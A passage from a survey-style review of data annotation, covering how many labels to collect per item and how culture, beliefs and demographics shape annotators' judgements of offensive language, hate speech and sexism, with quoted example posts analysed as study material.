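| 3 | 970 | 480 |
| 5 | 820 | 510 |
| 9 | 640 | 480 |

When examples are free to collect, it is best to label each one once and let the errors average out in training, but labelling each one several times is better when they are expensive, as medical scans are.

The rule assumes that every new example is as useful as the last, but new examples help less once a model has seen many. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, simulated the choice between relabelling existing examples and labelling new ones, assuming that unlabelled items were free. On a mushroom dataset, relabelling 100 existing examples beat adding new ones when annotators were right 60% of the time. With 50 examples and annotators who were right 80% of the time, adding new ones was better,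 because the model still had much to learn from new examples and the labels had less room to improve.

Collecting five labels per item beat collecting one on 11 of 12 datasets and roughly tied on the other. In this comparison, annotators were right 60% of the time and an item cost three times as much as a label. Using the split of votes as a soft label worked at least as well as using only the winning label. When annotators were right 80% of the time, soft labels no longer had an advantage.

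Khetan and colleagues make a stronger case for labelling new items rather than relabelling old ones. Their method trains a model on the labels, estimates each worker's reliability by comparing their labels with the model's predictions, then retrains the model using those estimates. It can spot careless workers even if nobody else labels the same items, provided each worker labels enough items. They proved that, with this method and plenty of free unlabelled items, one label per item is best if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their experiments, including the one with real MS-COCO labels, one label per item was best even with less accurate workers.

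In simulations in *ActiveLab* (2023), by contrast, collecting several labels for some items did as well as or better than giving each labelled item a single label, even when there were far more items than the budget could cover. The advantage grew as annotators became less accurate. The two results are compatible because ActiveLab chooses which items to relabel rather than spreading the extra labels evenly.

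Accuracy depends a good deal on which items get extra labels. Sheng and colleagues started with three labels per item, from annotators who were right 60% of the time, and compared ways of distributing additional labels. Spreading them evenly gave an average accuracy of 73.7% across 12 datasets. Concentrating them on items where both the annotators' votes and the model were uncertain gave 79.5%.

Relabelling the items with the most evenly split votes worked badly. It used most of the budget on a few items that stayed split, and it never returned to items that every annotator had given the same wrong label. With annotators this unreliable, three matching votes are wrong 23% of the time.

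*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) recommends labelling every item once if the budget allows, then repeatedly adding a label to the item whose answer is least certain. Alternatively, it suggests collecting labels for each item until the answer is certain enough, with a cap so that a few images that are impossible to label don't use up the budget. For test sets, Northcutt and colleagues advise paying for high-quality labels even if the training labels have to be cheaper, because a model can average out errors in its training data, but nothing corrects for wrong labels in the test set.

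## How culture and identity change what annotators call offensive

Methods for combining labels work best when each item has one right answer. With offensive language, two people can read a post with equal care, follow the same instructions and still disagree. One may know a slang word the other doesn't. They may also differ over which groups need protection, what is rude, or how bad a remark must be to count as offensive.

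### A joke about Harlem

By majority vote, annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore and the United States called this joke hate speech, while annotators in South Africa did not: "Why did they plant trees in harlem? For free public transit."

The joke contains no slur or swear word. To see the insult, a reader has to know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood in New York and recognise the old racist comparison of Black people to monkeys, which travel by swinging between trees. Annotators who called the joke hateful were presumably judging that comparison. The South Africans may have seen only a strange remark about trees and transport. It seems unlikely that they were indifferent to anti-Black racism, because 77% of them were Black.

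But nobody asked the annotators for their reasons, and each country's label came from only five votes. Suppose 70% of people in every country would call the joke hateful. A majority of five annotators would call it hateful 84% of the time. Exactly one of the five countries would disagree with the rest about 40% of the time, even though opinion is the same in all five, so it takes many posts to show that countries really differ.

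The joke comes from CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts that Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built for *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. They took 980 posts from an earlier, mostly American dataset. To find the other 600, they asked residents of Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa which groups people insult there and in what words, then searched Reddit and YouTube comments. Five annotators in each of those four countries and the United States labelled every post.

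All 1,061 annotators saw hate speech defined as offensive language that targets people for inherent characteristics such as race, religion or gender. The instructions also told them to judge as people of their own nationality would. That may have exaggerated the differences between countries, if some annotators reported what they thought their compatriots believed.

All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. On average, a pair of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts. Agreement was highest between Australia and Britain, at 83.7%, and lowest between Singapore and South Africa, at 74%.

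To see how much of this disagreement came from nationality, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels on each post. These mixed groups agreed on about 81% of posts, only two percentage points more than pairs of countries did on average. The researchers could rule out chance as the cause of this gap, because the random results had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But most of the disagreement between countries would have appeared between any two groups of five people. Nationality seemed to matter more for some pairs, since the agreement rate for Singapore and South Africa was 7 points lower than for random groups.

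The "I don't know" answers are better evidence that local knowledge matters. On posts from South Africa, Australians chose this answer 14% of the time and South Africans 4%. On posts from Singapore, British annotators chose it 10% of the time and Singaporeans 3%.

American annotators rarely answered "I don't know", wherever the posts came from. They were experienced Mechanical Turk workers, and the task warned that the researchers might reject the work of anyone who kept giving that answer. Annotators who fear losing their pay have a reason to guess, and guessing hides their ignorance from the dataset's builders.

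Two of the researchers also examined 400 posts on which annotators from different countries had disagreed. They attributed 44% of the disagreements to ambiguity and 38% to subjectivity, and sarcasm was the most common specific cause. For example, "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?" could be friendly teasing or mockery. These explanations were the two researchers' own interpretations, and they agreed only moderately before discussing them (a kappa of 0.56).

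Country is also hard to separate from other differences between the annotators. About 73% of the South Africans and 60% of the Singaporeans were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans. The researchers recruited the Americans on Mechanical Turk, the Singaporeans on Tictag and everyone else on Prolific.

Lee and colleagues report that annotators from countries with less similar cultures agreed less (a correlation of −0.66). But on their index of cultural distance, every pair of countries that includes Singapore scores above 2 and every other pair scores below 0.5. The correlation mostly reflects the difference between Singapore and the other countries, and it doesn't show whether culture, age or platform made the Singaporean annotators different.

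### Moral values in 21 countries

Annotators who understand a post equally well may still judge it by different values. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions for *D3CODE*. Each person rated 40 English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

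The participants then answered a 36-item questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. Care means avoiding harm to others, and purity means avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) used the same data and found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in both Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). The largest gap was 0.39 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Regional differences remained after controlling separately for age, gender and social status.

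Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Even when regions differ, knowing a person's region does little to predict how they will rate a comment.

Moral values explained some of the differences between individuals. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the same difference in purity corresponded to an increase of 0.05 points. A country's average care score had a larger estimated effect, 0.27 points, but with only 21 countries the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

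Xu and Jurgens cite this research as evidence that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture does, but the data support a more cautious conclusion. The 39.5% includes every lasting difference between people, such as experience of abuse or a habit of giving high ratings, and the measured effects of care and purity were small. Culture may also shape the moral values themselves.

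Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. The standard deviation of the regions' majority labels was 0.47 for these comments and 0.41 for randomly selected contested ones. This fits the idea that people differ over which groups are vulnerable, although the labels don't record whom an annotator wanted to protect.

One commenter asked whether growing American support for "adultery (abortion, same sex marriage, even theft)" changes God's law. Majorities of annotators in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian region called the comment offensive, but majorities in Western Europe, Oceania, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere did not.

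The regions do not divide neatly into religious and secular. Some annotators may have objected to the comment listing gay marriage alongside theft, and others to its claim that most Americans approve of sin. Annotators with opposite values could therefore have given the same label. Those who called the comment inoffensive could have agreed with it or seen it as an ordinary religious opinion. Asking annotators for their reasons would help to separate these cases, and *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) did so by collecting written comments from people rating AI-generated images.

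### Race, politics and manners in the United States

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined how Americans' beliefs affect what they find offensive or racist. In the first of two studies, 641 Mechanical Turk workers each rated the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, such as "Where is white history month?" Five were harmless posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The last five, such as a complaint about mosquito bites, contained swearing but no insults.

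The workers then answered questions about their politics and beliefs. The scale for racist beliefs measured denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. The table shows how strongly each attitude correlated with the workers' average ratings. A dash means the researchers found no significant correlation.

| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
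|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.47 | – | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

The correlations are large for anti-Black posts, where the score for racist beliefs alone accounts for about a third of the variation in people's ratings of how racist the posts were. The correlations for African American English are tiny by comparison.

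Annotators' race affected their ratings less than their beliefs did. Black annotators gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59 for white annotators. The two groups did not differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English.

The strongest correlation is partly circular, because some of the posts expressed the beliefs that the scale measured. One said that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Annotators who share that view are unlikely to label the post racist, since that would mean calling themselves racist. Their label may be careful, but it mainly records whether they agree with the post.

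In their second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate a wider selection of 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. People who scored higher on racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a coefficient of −0.19). Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive (0.14) and more racist (0.21). Some of those posts also contained swearing or slurs, so the conservatives may have objected to particular words more than to the dialect.

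The gap was wider, at 0.47, for posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Unfamiliarity with the slur's friendly use may explain part of the gap, but Chance and colleagues found that people disagree about such slurs even within the communities that use them.

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people across four tasks. Pei and Jurgens recruited the annotators on Prolific in proportions that matched the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive they found Reddit comments, and in another, 506 rated the politeness of work emails, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

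Pei and Jurgens estimated the differences between groups after allowing for which comment or email people were rating and for their other recorded characteristics. Their results imply these gaps, in points on the scale:

| Comparison | Offensiveness of comments | Politeness of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, compared with white | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| Hispanic annotators, compared with white | −0.30 | 0.00 |
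| Aged 60–64, compared with 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Aged 25–29, compared with 18–25 | −0.19 | +0.29 |
| Women, compared with men | −0.02 | −0.04 |

The gap between Black and white annotators is close to the 0.26 points that Sap and colleagues found for anti-Black posts. The absence of a gender gap in offensiveness differs from their first study, in which women rated the anti-Black posts about a third of a standard deviation more offensive than men did. Gender may affect ratings of only some kinds of content.

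Annotators of different ages may disagree because they have different ideas of good manners. Pei and Jurgens cite research showing that young people swear among friends but avoid swearing in front of their elders, so a Reddit comment full of swearing may seem normal to one generation and rude to another. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of POPQUORN and a dataset of hate speech, found that hateful words influenced older annotators' choices more than younger annotators'. If older annotators rely more on such words, they might disagree less with younger ones about insults that don't contain them.

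The POPQUORN estimates look more certain than they are because the statistical model did not account for some people being consistently stricter than others. Each person rated 50 comments, so a few unusually strict or lenient people can create what looks like a reliable difference between groups, especially when a group is small.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the offensiveness scores that the same comments had in an earlier dataset. White annotators' average ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with those scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens suggest that most of the earlier annotators were white. That may be true, but the comparison favours the largest group because an average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating. Each comment had about nine ratings, of which probably only one came from a Black annotator.

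### Where people draw the line

Annotators can agree about which posts are worse and still label them differently. For example, two people might both score three posts at 3, 5 and 7 out of 10 for nastiness, but one calls anything above 4 offensive and the other calls anything above 6 offensive. They would label only the middle post differently.

Disagreements often cluster around the line between hateful and offensive speech. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal. It found that 42.6% of disagreements were between "hateful" and "offensive", compared with the third expected if disagreements were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels. Annotators disagreed about 67.9% of the offensive posts and 35.5% of the normal ones. The paper attributes this to people's different thresholds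 for hatred, although a vague definition of hatred could produce the same pattern.

Many projects don't define hate speech for their annotators, or at least don't publish the definition. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 23 reported no definition of the term.

Giving annotators a definition of offensive language reduces regional differences but does not remove them. In the 21-country study, half of the participants read a definition that described extremely offensive language as profanity, or as very rude or vulgar wording meant to insult someone. The statistic comparing variation between regions with variation within them was about a fifth lower for this half. Significant regional differences remained, perhaps because people still had to decide what counts as very rude.

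### Judging a chatbot's replies

Similar disagreements arise when people judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe. The *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an undesirable answer. In one part, 123 raters in the US each judged the same 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" counted as a judgement that the conversation was unsafe. The other part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the US and India.

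After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, 33% of the ratings on the 350 conversations were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe". Safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the experts thought the conversation was unsafe and most raters thought it was safe. The experts write rating guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter standard rather than noticed dangers that ordinary raters missed.

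Aroyo and colleagues also compared agreement among raters of the same race. Latino raters agreed most by an agreement coefficient, but white raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. Whether one group agrees more than another can therefore depend on the measure.

The effect of gender on safety ratings can also depend on race. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found no clear difference in ratings by race alone or by gender alone. But among Asian raters, women reported fewer safety problems than men, while among white and South Asian raters, women reported more. These differences would partly cancel out in a comparison of all women with all men.

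Later research applied the same approach to AI-generated images. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that women gave an average harm rating of 1.08 out of 4, and men 0.85. The difference was highly statistically significant but small. A randomly chosen woman would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen man about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. *Whose View of Safety?* reports that, in a similar set of ratings, Black raters agreed more closely with policy-based judgements about bias.

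### Language, rating scales and carelessness

Someone reading in a second language may miss an insult or mistake a harmless idiom for one. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing countries where English is widely spoken, and the American studies largely avoid it. D3CODE accepted only people who said they were highly proficient in English, but did not test them.

Participants in D3CODE could also say that they didn't understand a comment. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. Readers in China and Vietnam probably didn't understand these English comments better than Americans did. They may have been less willing to admit confusion, or may not have noticed what they had missed. Language could therefore explain some of the low ratings from the Sinosphere, but it can't easily explain the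 equally low ratings from Oceania, where the participants lived in Australia and New Zealand.

Groups may also use a rating scale differently. In POPQUORN, Black annotators gave higher ratings than white annotators for both offensiveness and politeness. A general tendency to choose higher numbers would produce both results. Subtracting the politeness gap of 0.13 points from the offensiveness gap of 0.29 would leave about 0.16, but this is a rough check because different people did the two tasks. Such a tendency can't explain the results for people aged 25 to 29, who gave higher politeness ratings than the youngest adults but lower offensiveness ratings.

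The results from Sap and colleagues are harder to attribute to differences in how people use the rating scale. People with racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and posts in African American English as slightly more offensive. Someone who tended to avoid high ratings would have rated both kinds of post lower.

D3CODE is more vulnerable to this problem because it used rating scales for both offensiveness and moral values. Davani and colleagues found one cluster of people who agreed strongly with statements about all six values, most of them from the Indian region, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. Some may hold all six values strongly, but others may just tend to choose high numbers. That habit would create a link between care and offensiveness even if the two were unrelated. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) offers measures of how a group's scores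 respond to the severity of the content, which can distinguish a group that gives high scores to everything from one that reacts more strongly to serious harm.

Yes-or-no labels avoid the problem of a five-point scale, but each person still has to choose a threshold. Even with these labels, a difference between groups may reflect skill rather than opinion. In another POPQUORN task, people answered reading-comprehension questions that had correct answers, and those with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher on F1 than those with only a high-school education.

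Carelessness could also explain differences between groups. Random mistakes make labels less consistent, but they don't usually make one group seem stricter than another unless that group is more careless. Lee and colleagues hid four attention checks among each annotator's posts and kept only the labels from people who passed all four.

Even so, the two least similar countries, Singapore and South Africa, also had the lowest agreement among their own annotators, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.34 and 0.35, compared with 0.46 for the United States. When a country's annotators disagree more, the majority label from five of them is less stable and will match other countries' majority labels less often. Some of the difference between Singapore and South Africa could therefore come from label noise rather than culture.

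Davani and colleagues removed anyone from D3CODE who called even one of five harmless control comments offensive. An inattentive person who kept choosing "not offensive" would pass that test, so they also removed people who gave similar answers throughout or worked unusually fast or slowly. Participants in China still stood out, with an average rating below 0.6. More than two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50, a much larger share than elsewhere, so the researchers suspected that the sample might be unusual.

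The regional differences remained without the Chinese data. People in countries culturally closer to the US gave lower offensiveness ratings, but this pattern was significant only without the Chinese data (p = 0.005, compared with p = 0.18 when China was included).

Removing annotators who seem careless can change whose views a dataset contains. Quality checks for the 350 chatbot conversations removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, according to the published counts. The researchers looked for signs such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Those are reasonable warning signs, but an annotator who sincerely thought every conversation was safe would look the same as one who hadn't read them. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere disagreement from noise.

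## How annotators differ over sexism

Careful readers who share a language and a country can still disagree about sexism, because they disagree about how men and women should live. Open insults cause less disagreement. In *Let-Mi*, Mulki and Ghanem (2021) had two women and a man label tweets in Levantine Arabic connected with the accounts of seven female journalists who covered protests in Lebanon. All three agreed on 84% of the tweets, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83. Among the remaining tweets, sarcastic ones divided the annotators regardless of gender, while the women took violent threats more seriously than the man did.

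Much sexism contains no insult. Psychologists distinguish hostile sexism, which is openly contemptuous, from benevolent sexism, which sounds kind but keeps women in a restricted role. *Overview of EXIST 2023* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2023) gives this example: "Women must be loved and respected, always treat them like a fragile glass." One reader may see a compliment, and another the idea that women are weak. A joke can mock a stereotype or just repeat it. A believer may read religious advice on dress as a reminder of a duty, while someone else may see it as an attempt to control women.

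### Three annotators and 964 tweets

For *ArMIS*, Almanea and Poesio (2022) collected Arabic tweets in October 2020, when Saudis were arguing over reforms that let women drive and hold senior government jobs. Three people labelled 964 of the tweets as misogynistic or not: a woman who described her Islamic beliefs as liberal, a woman who described hers as moderate, and a man who described his as conservative. Almanea and Poesio gave them guidelines listing kinds of misogyny, such as stereotyping, threats and dominance, and asked them to judge from their own perspective.

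Fleiss' kappa for all three annotators was 0.525. It was 0.572 between the two women, 0.552 between the moderate woman and the conservative man, and 0.444 between the liberal woman and the conservative man. The two annotators furthest apart in belief agreed least, but they also differed in gender.

The liberal woman flagged the fewest tweets, at 32%, compared with 44% for the conservative man and 46% for the moderate woman. Almanea and Poesio found that the two women's totals differed by more than chance would explain, but the moderate woman's and the conservative man's did not, so they suggested that belief predicts judgements better than gender does.

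But that test compares only how many tweets each person flagged, not which ones. The published kappas imply that the moderate woman and the conservative man disagreed on about 22% of the tweets, slightly more than the two women, who disagreed on 20%. The man and the moderate woman each flagged tweets that the other didn't, in nearly equal numbers, so their totals were similar.

Three annotators are enough to show that people given the same guidelines disagree on about a third of such tweets, but too few to show how liberals, conservatives, men or women judge them. The only man was also the only conservative, and no two annotators had the same level of belief. Each also had personal habits. For example, the liberal woman may have used the word "misogyny" only for severe cases, which another liberal woman might not have done.

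Almanea and Poesio then asked 32 people, half of them women, to label 11 especially controversial tweets from the dataset. The table compares the share of tweets called misogynistic in the two studies:

| Religious belief | 964 tweets, one annotator each | 11 tweets, 32 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 32% (woman) | 80% (5 people) |
| Moderate | 46% (woman) | 72% (24 people) |
| Conservative | 44% (man) | 39% (3 men) |

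This time liberals flagged the most and conservatives the fewest. The link with political belief was statistically significant (p = 0.0001), but it depends heavily on three conservative men. Liberal and moderate men both flagged 73%. The test also treated all 352 labels as independent, although each person gave 11, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Moderate women flagged 71% of the tweets and moderate men flagged 73%. This comparison is the study's best evidence that gender mattered little, because the 24 people in it described their beliefs similarly. However, it covers only 11 tweets. The reversal among liberals and conservatives remains unexplained. The controversial tweets may have contained more statements about tradition and fewer insults, or the original three annotators may not have been typical.

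### Nine annotators and three dialects

For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) built a larger dataset called MuDAS from 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. They searched for videos on topics such as divorce, women's work and inheritance, so that sexist and harmless comments would come from the same discussions. Two men and one woman labelled all the comments in each dialect. All nine annotators were native speakers aged 20 to 31.

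In the first pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga selected participants by country of residence alone. Some participants, including a person of another nationality and a national who was born and lived outside the region, gave labels that differed sharply from the others'. The researchers then required annotators to be nationals who were born in the country and still lived there. This requirement suits a dataset meant to record how each community judges sexism, but it also defines who counts as part of the community. An Egyptian raised abroad might judge differently without being careless, and the final agreement figures exclude such people.

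Even these similar annotators agreed only about as well as the three in ArMIS. Fleiss' kappa was 0.532 overall, ranging from 0.486 for the Saudi comments to 0.565 for the Egyptian ones, and the annotators disagreed on 34% of comments.

Carelessness explains little of this disagreement. On average, annotators answered 98% of the gold questions correctly. When they saw 96 comments again in later batches, they repeated their own earlier label 93% of the time, while two different annotators agreed on only about 77% of comments. The gap suggests lasting differences between people, although it could have been inflated if annotators remembered their earlier labels or if the repeated comments were unusually easy.

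Some annotators were stricter than others. The most lenient Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of comments sexist, and the strictest labelled 55%. But the three Egyptian annotators had similar rates, between 32% and 36%, and still disagreed on 30% of comments. If they had ranked the comments in the same order and differed only in how sexist a comment had to be before they labelled it sexist, they would have agreed much more often.

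Bazaid and Zubiaga also used the dataset to compare AI models. They fine-tuned two Arabic language models, AraBERT and MARBERT, on the majority labels, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition of sexism and some labelled examples. All three models disagreed with the majority label more often on contested comments (30% to 45%) than on unanimous ones (9% to 23%). Each contested comment also had one annotator out of three who disagreed with the majority, so many of the models' "errors" match the outvoted annotator's judgement.

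GPT-5.6 Terra and AraBERT had similar overall scores, 0.80 and 0.77 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for sexist and non-sexist comments. But GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much and the fine-tuned models missed too much:

- Between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were comments that it called sexist and most annotators did not. For the fine-tuned models, the figure was 42% to 58%.
- The fine-tuned models missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three annotators had called sexist, compared with 3% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

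One Egyptian comment reads "Sister, the hijab is an obligation for us as Muslim women, not a choice". All three annotators said it was not sexist, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged it. A Saudi comment reads "the wife's duty is obedience and raising the children". Two of the three annotators called it sexist, but the fine-tuned models did not flag it.

One person sorted 245 of the errors by content. Of the 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and the fine-tuned models got right, 35 gave religious or modesty advice. Annotators had unanimously labelled 23 of those 35 not sexist, so religious advice on dress doesn't always divide a group of annotators. People chosen for their shared background may agree about it, and the disagreement then appears only when their judgements are compared with those of people outside the group.

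Bazaid and Zubiaga say their data can't show whether GPT-5.6 Terra is biased against religious content or applies different gender norms from the annotators'. Either way, a platform that relied on GPT-5.6 Terra might remove religious discussion that local readers accept. A platform that relied on the fine-tuned models might leave up demeaning comments that contain no insult.

How accurate a model seems also depends on which annotator's labels the researchers use. On the Moroccan test comments, GPT-5.6 Terra's labels matched those of the two stricter annotators 83% to 85% of the time, but those of the more lenient one only 73%. MuDAS can't show whether Moroccans and Egyptians would disagree about the same comment, because each group labelled only comments in its own dialect.

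### Balanced panels

Plaza and colleagues recruited far more annotators for EXIST 2023, a public competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets. They found 1,065 people on Prolific and had six of them, balanced by gender and age, label each of the 10,034 tweets. Two experts on gender wrote the guidelines and warned annotators that sexism can sound friendly or funny.

Annotators had to answer "yes" if a tweet was sexist, described a sexist situation or criticised sexist behaviour. A woman's account of a stranger putting his hand on her leg on the subway therefore counted as a "yes". Anyone who forgot this unusual rule would have answered "no", and the mistake would look like a difference of opinion.

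The majority labels leave out about 12% of the tweets because their annotators split three to three. If all three women on a panel called a tweet sexist and all three men disagreed, the tweet would be left out. A balanced panel therefore doesn't guarantee that a dispute between men and women will appear in a model's training data. But the organisers also released every individual label, so developers can still use the tied tweets.

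*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) examined the 348 people who had labelled the English training tweets. The share of tweets each person called sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93%, averaging 42%. Each person labelled only about 57 tweets, and different panels saw different ones, but chance alone would rarely move someone more than 20 points from the average. Some of the most extreme annotators may have been careless rather than unusually strict or lenient.

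The researchers sorted these annotators into three groups, mainly to separate strict from lenient ones. On average, the groups called 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets sexist. Group membership was not significantly linked to gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. An earlier analysis, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025), attributed about 8% of the variation in EXIST labels to annotators' demographic characteristics and found that the tweet's content mattered most.

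### Measuring attitudes directly

Attitudes may explain more than gender or age. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, took 1,200 texts from EDOS and 400 from DOM, two English datasets of sexist and misogynistic posts. They collected up to 23 new labels for each text from 43 Mechanical Turk workers in Britain, who also answered questions about three attitudes:

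- Right-wing authoritarianism, which involves cultural conservatism and traditional beliefs.
- Social dominance orientation, or support for hierarchies in which some groups have more power than others.
- Hostile neosexism, which includes opposition to women's demands and the belief that feminism has put men at an unfair disadvantage.

People who scored high on either social dominance or hostile neosexism had about 80% lower odds of calling a text sexist than people with moderate scores. Sap and colleagues found a similar pattern for racist beliefs and anti-Black posts.

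High authoritarianism had the opposite effect, multiplying the odds by about 14. This estimate is very imprecise (the plausible range is about 2 to 90), and people with "very high" scores did not differ significantly from those with moderate ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the result may reflect authoritarianism's association with benevolent sexism. Authoritarian annotators might also object to crude language, as Americans with traditional values did in the earlier study. If so, two attitudes often called "conservative" could have opposite effects on labels, which might help explain the reversal in ArMIS.

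Men's odds of calling a text sexist were about three times women's, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several characteristics at once.

The poor quality of the labels casts doubt on all of these results. Agreement between annotators was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02). The new majority labels matched the original ones on 71% of the texts, whereas answering "not sexist" every time would have matched 78%. Attentive annotators in other studies agreed far more than this, even though people can differ sincerely about sexism.

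In the pilot for this project, *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence*, Abercrombie, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had 41 workers relabel 400 EDOS texts and also found little agreement (alpha = 0.11). They found no significant link between labels and either authoritarianism or social dominance, though people who scored higher on social dominance tended to call more texts sexist, the reverse of the later finding. Attitudes plausibly affect labels, but these two studies are weak evidence for the size, or even the direction, of the effects.

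### Is sexism a matter of opinion?

Keeping every annotator's label can imply that every view of sexism is equally valid. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, argue that this confuses hate with offence. (Abercrombie also worked on both relabelling studies.)

They argue that offence is a personal experience, and only the annotator knows how strong it is. An American, for example, is more likely than a European to be offended by someone burning the US flag. Sexism, by contrast, is prejudice, stereotyping or discrimination based on sex. Individuals hold stereotypes, but societies form and share them, and researchers can catalogue those in a particular culture. Whether a statement relies on a stereotype is therefore a question of fact for a given time and place, even if no reader is offended.

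On this view, an annotator who sees nothing wrong with "women need to be protected" hasn't shown that the statement isn't sexist. They may not recognise a stereotype that sounds positive, or they may agree with it and not want to call themselves sexist. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend asking annotators whether a text refers to a stereotype, and recording offence separately. They also suggest recruiting feminist scholars, activists or people with relevant lived experience, and letting annotators say when they lack the experience to judge.

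Some evidence supports their view that certain annotators notice more than others. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of tweets about immigration and Brexit labelled by three Muslim immigrants in Britain and three other people. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the Muslim annotators saw hate speech and the others did not. The Muslim annotators may have recognised attacks that the others missed, although they could also have had a lower threshold for hate speech.

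Almanea and Poesio, who would keep all judgements, suggest that whether annotators agree depends on whether their biases match. The high agreement in *Let-Mi* could then reflect similar views among its three annotators as well as clearer insults. Experts disagree too. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues describe a dataset in which specialists in gender studies labelled conversations with chatbots as abusive or not, and were unanimous on only 86% of them. Keeping every judgement also has a practical advantage, because a project can apply an expert's definition to its saved labels later but can't recover dissenting votes it has discarded.

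A tweet from ArMIS is difficult for both positions. It begins, "Brother, I apologize, you will be unfollowed, because the clip contains unveiled women", and says that sharing such a clip spreads "reprehensible acts". One of the three annotators called it misogynistic and the other two did not.

Cercas Curry and colleagues count beliefs about how a group ought to be as stereotypes, and the tweet assumes that women ought to be veiled. By that standard, the lone annotator was probably right and the majority label wrong, whether or not anyone took offence. But Cercas Curry and colleagues also say that sexism depends on cultural norms, and the tweet was written when Saudis were openly arguing about women's place in public life. A religious conservative and a feminist could both claim to know the local norm. The researchers accept that norms have fuzzy boundaries and that communities have to negotiate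 them, but this leaves an annotator without a clear answer.

Keeping all the labels preserves the dissent, but one vote out of three is hard to interpret. It doesn't mean that a third of Arabic speakers would call the tweet misogynistic, and it doesn't show whether the dissenting annotator recognised a stereotype, felt offended or made a mistake.

Annotators would give more information if they answered two separate questions, first whether the tweet implies a rule about how women should dress, and then whether they think the rule demeans women. All three might answer yes to the first and still disagree about the second. That disagreement would clearly be about values, and a project that needed a single label would have to choose a standard and state it in the instructions.

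## How well group membership predicts one annotator's judgement

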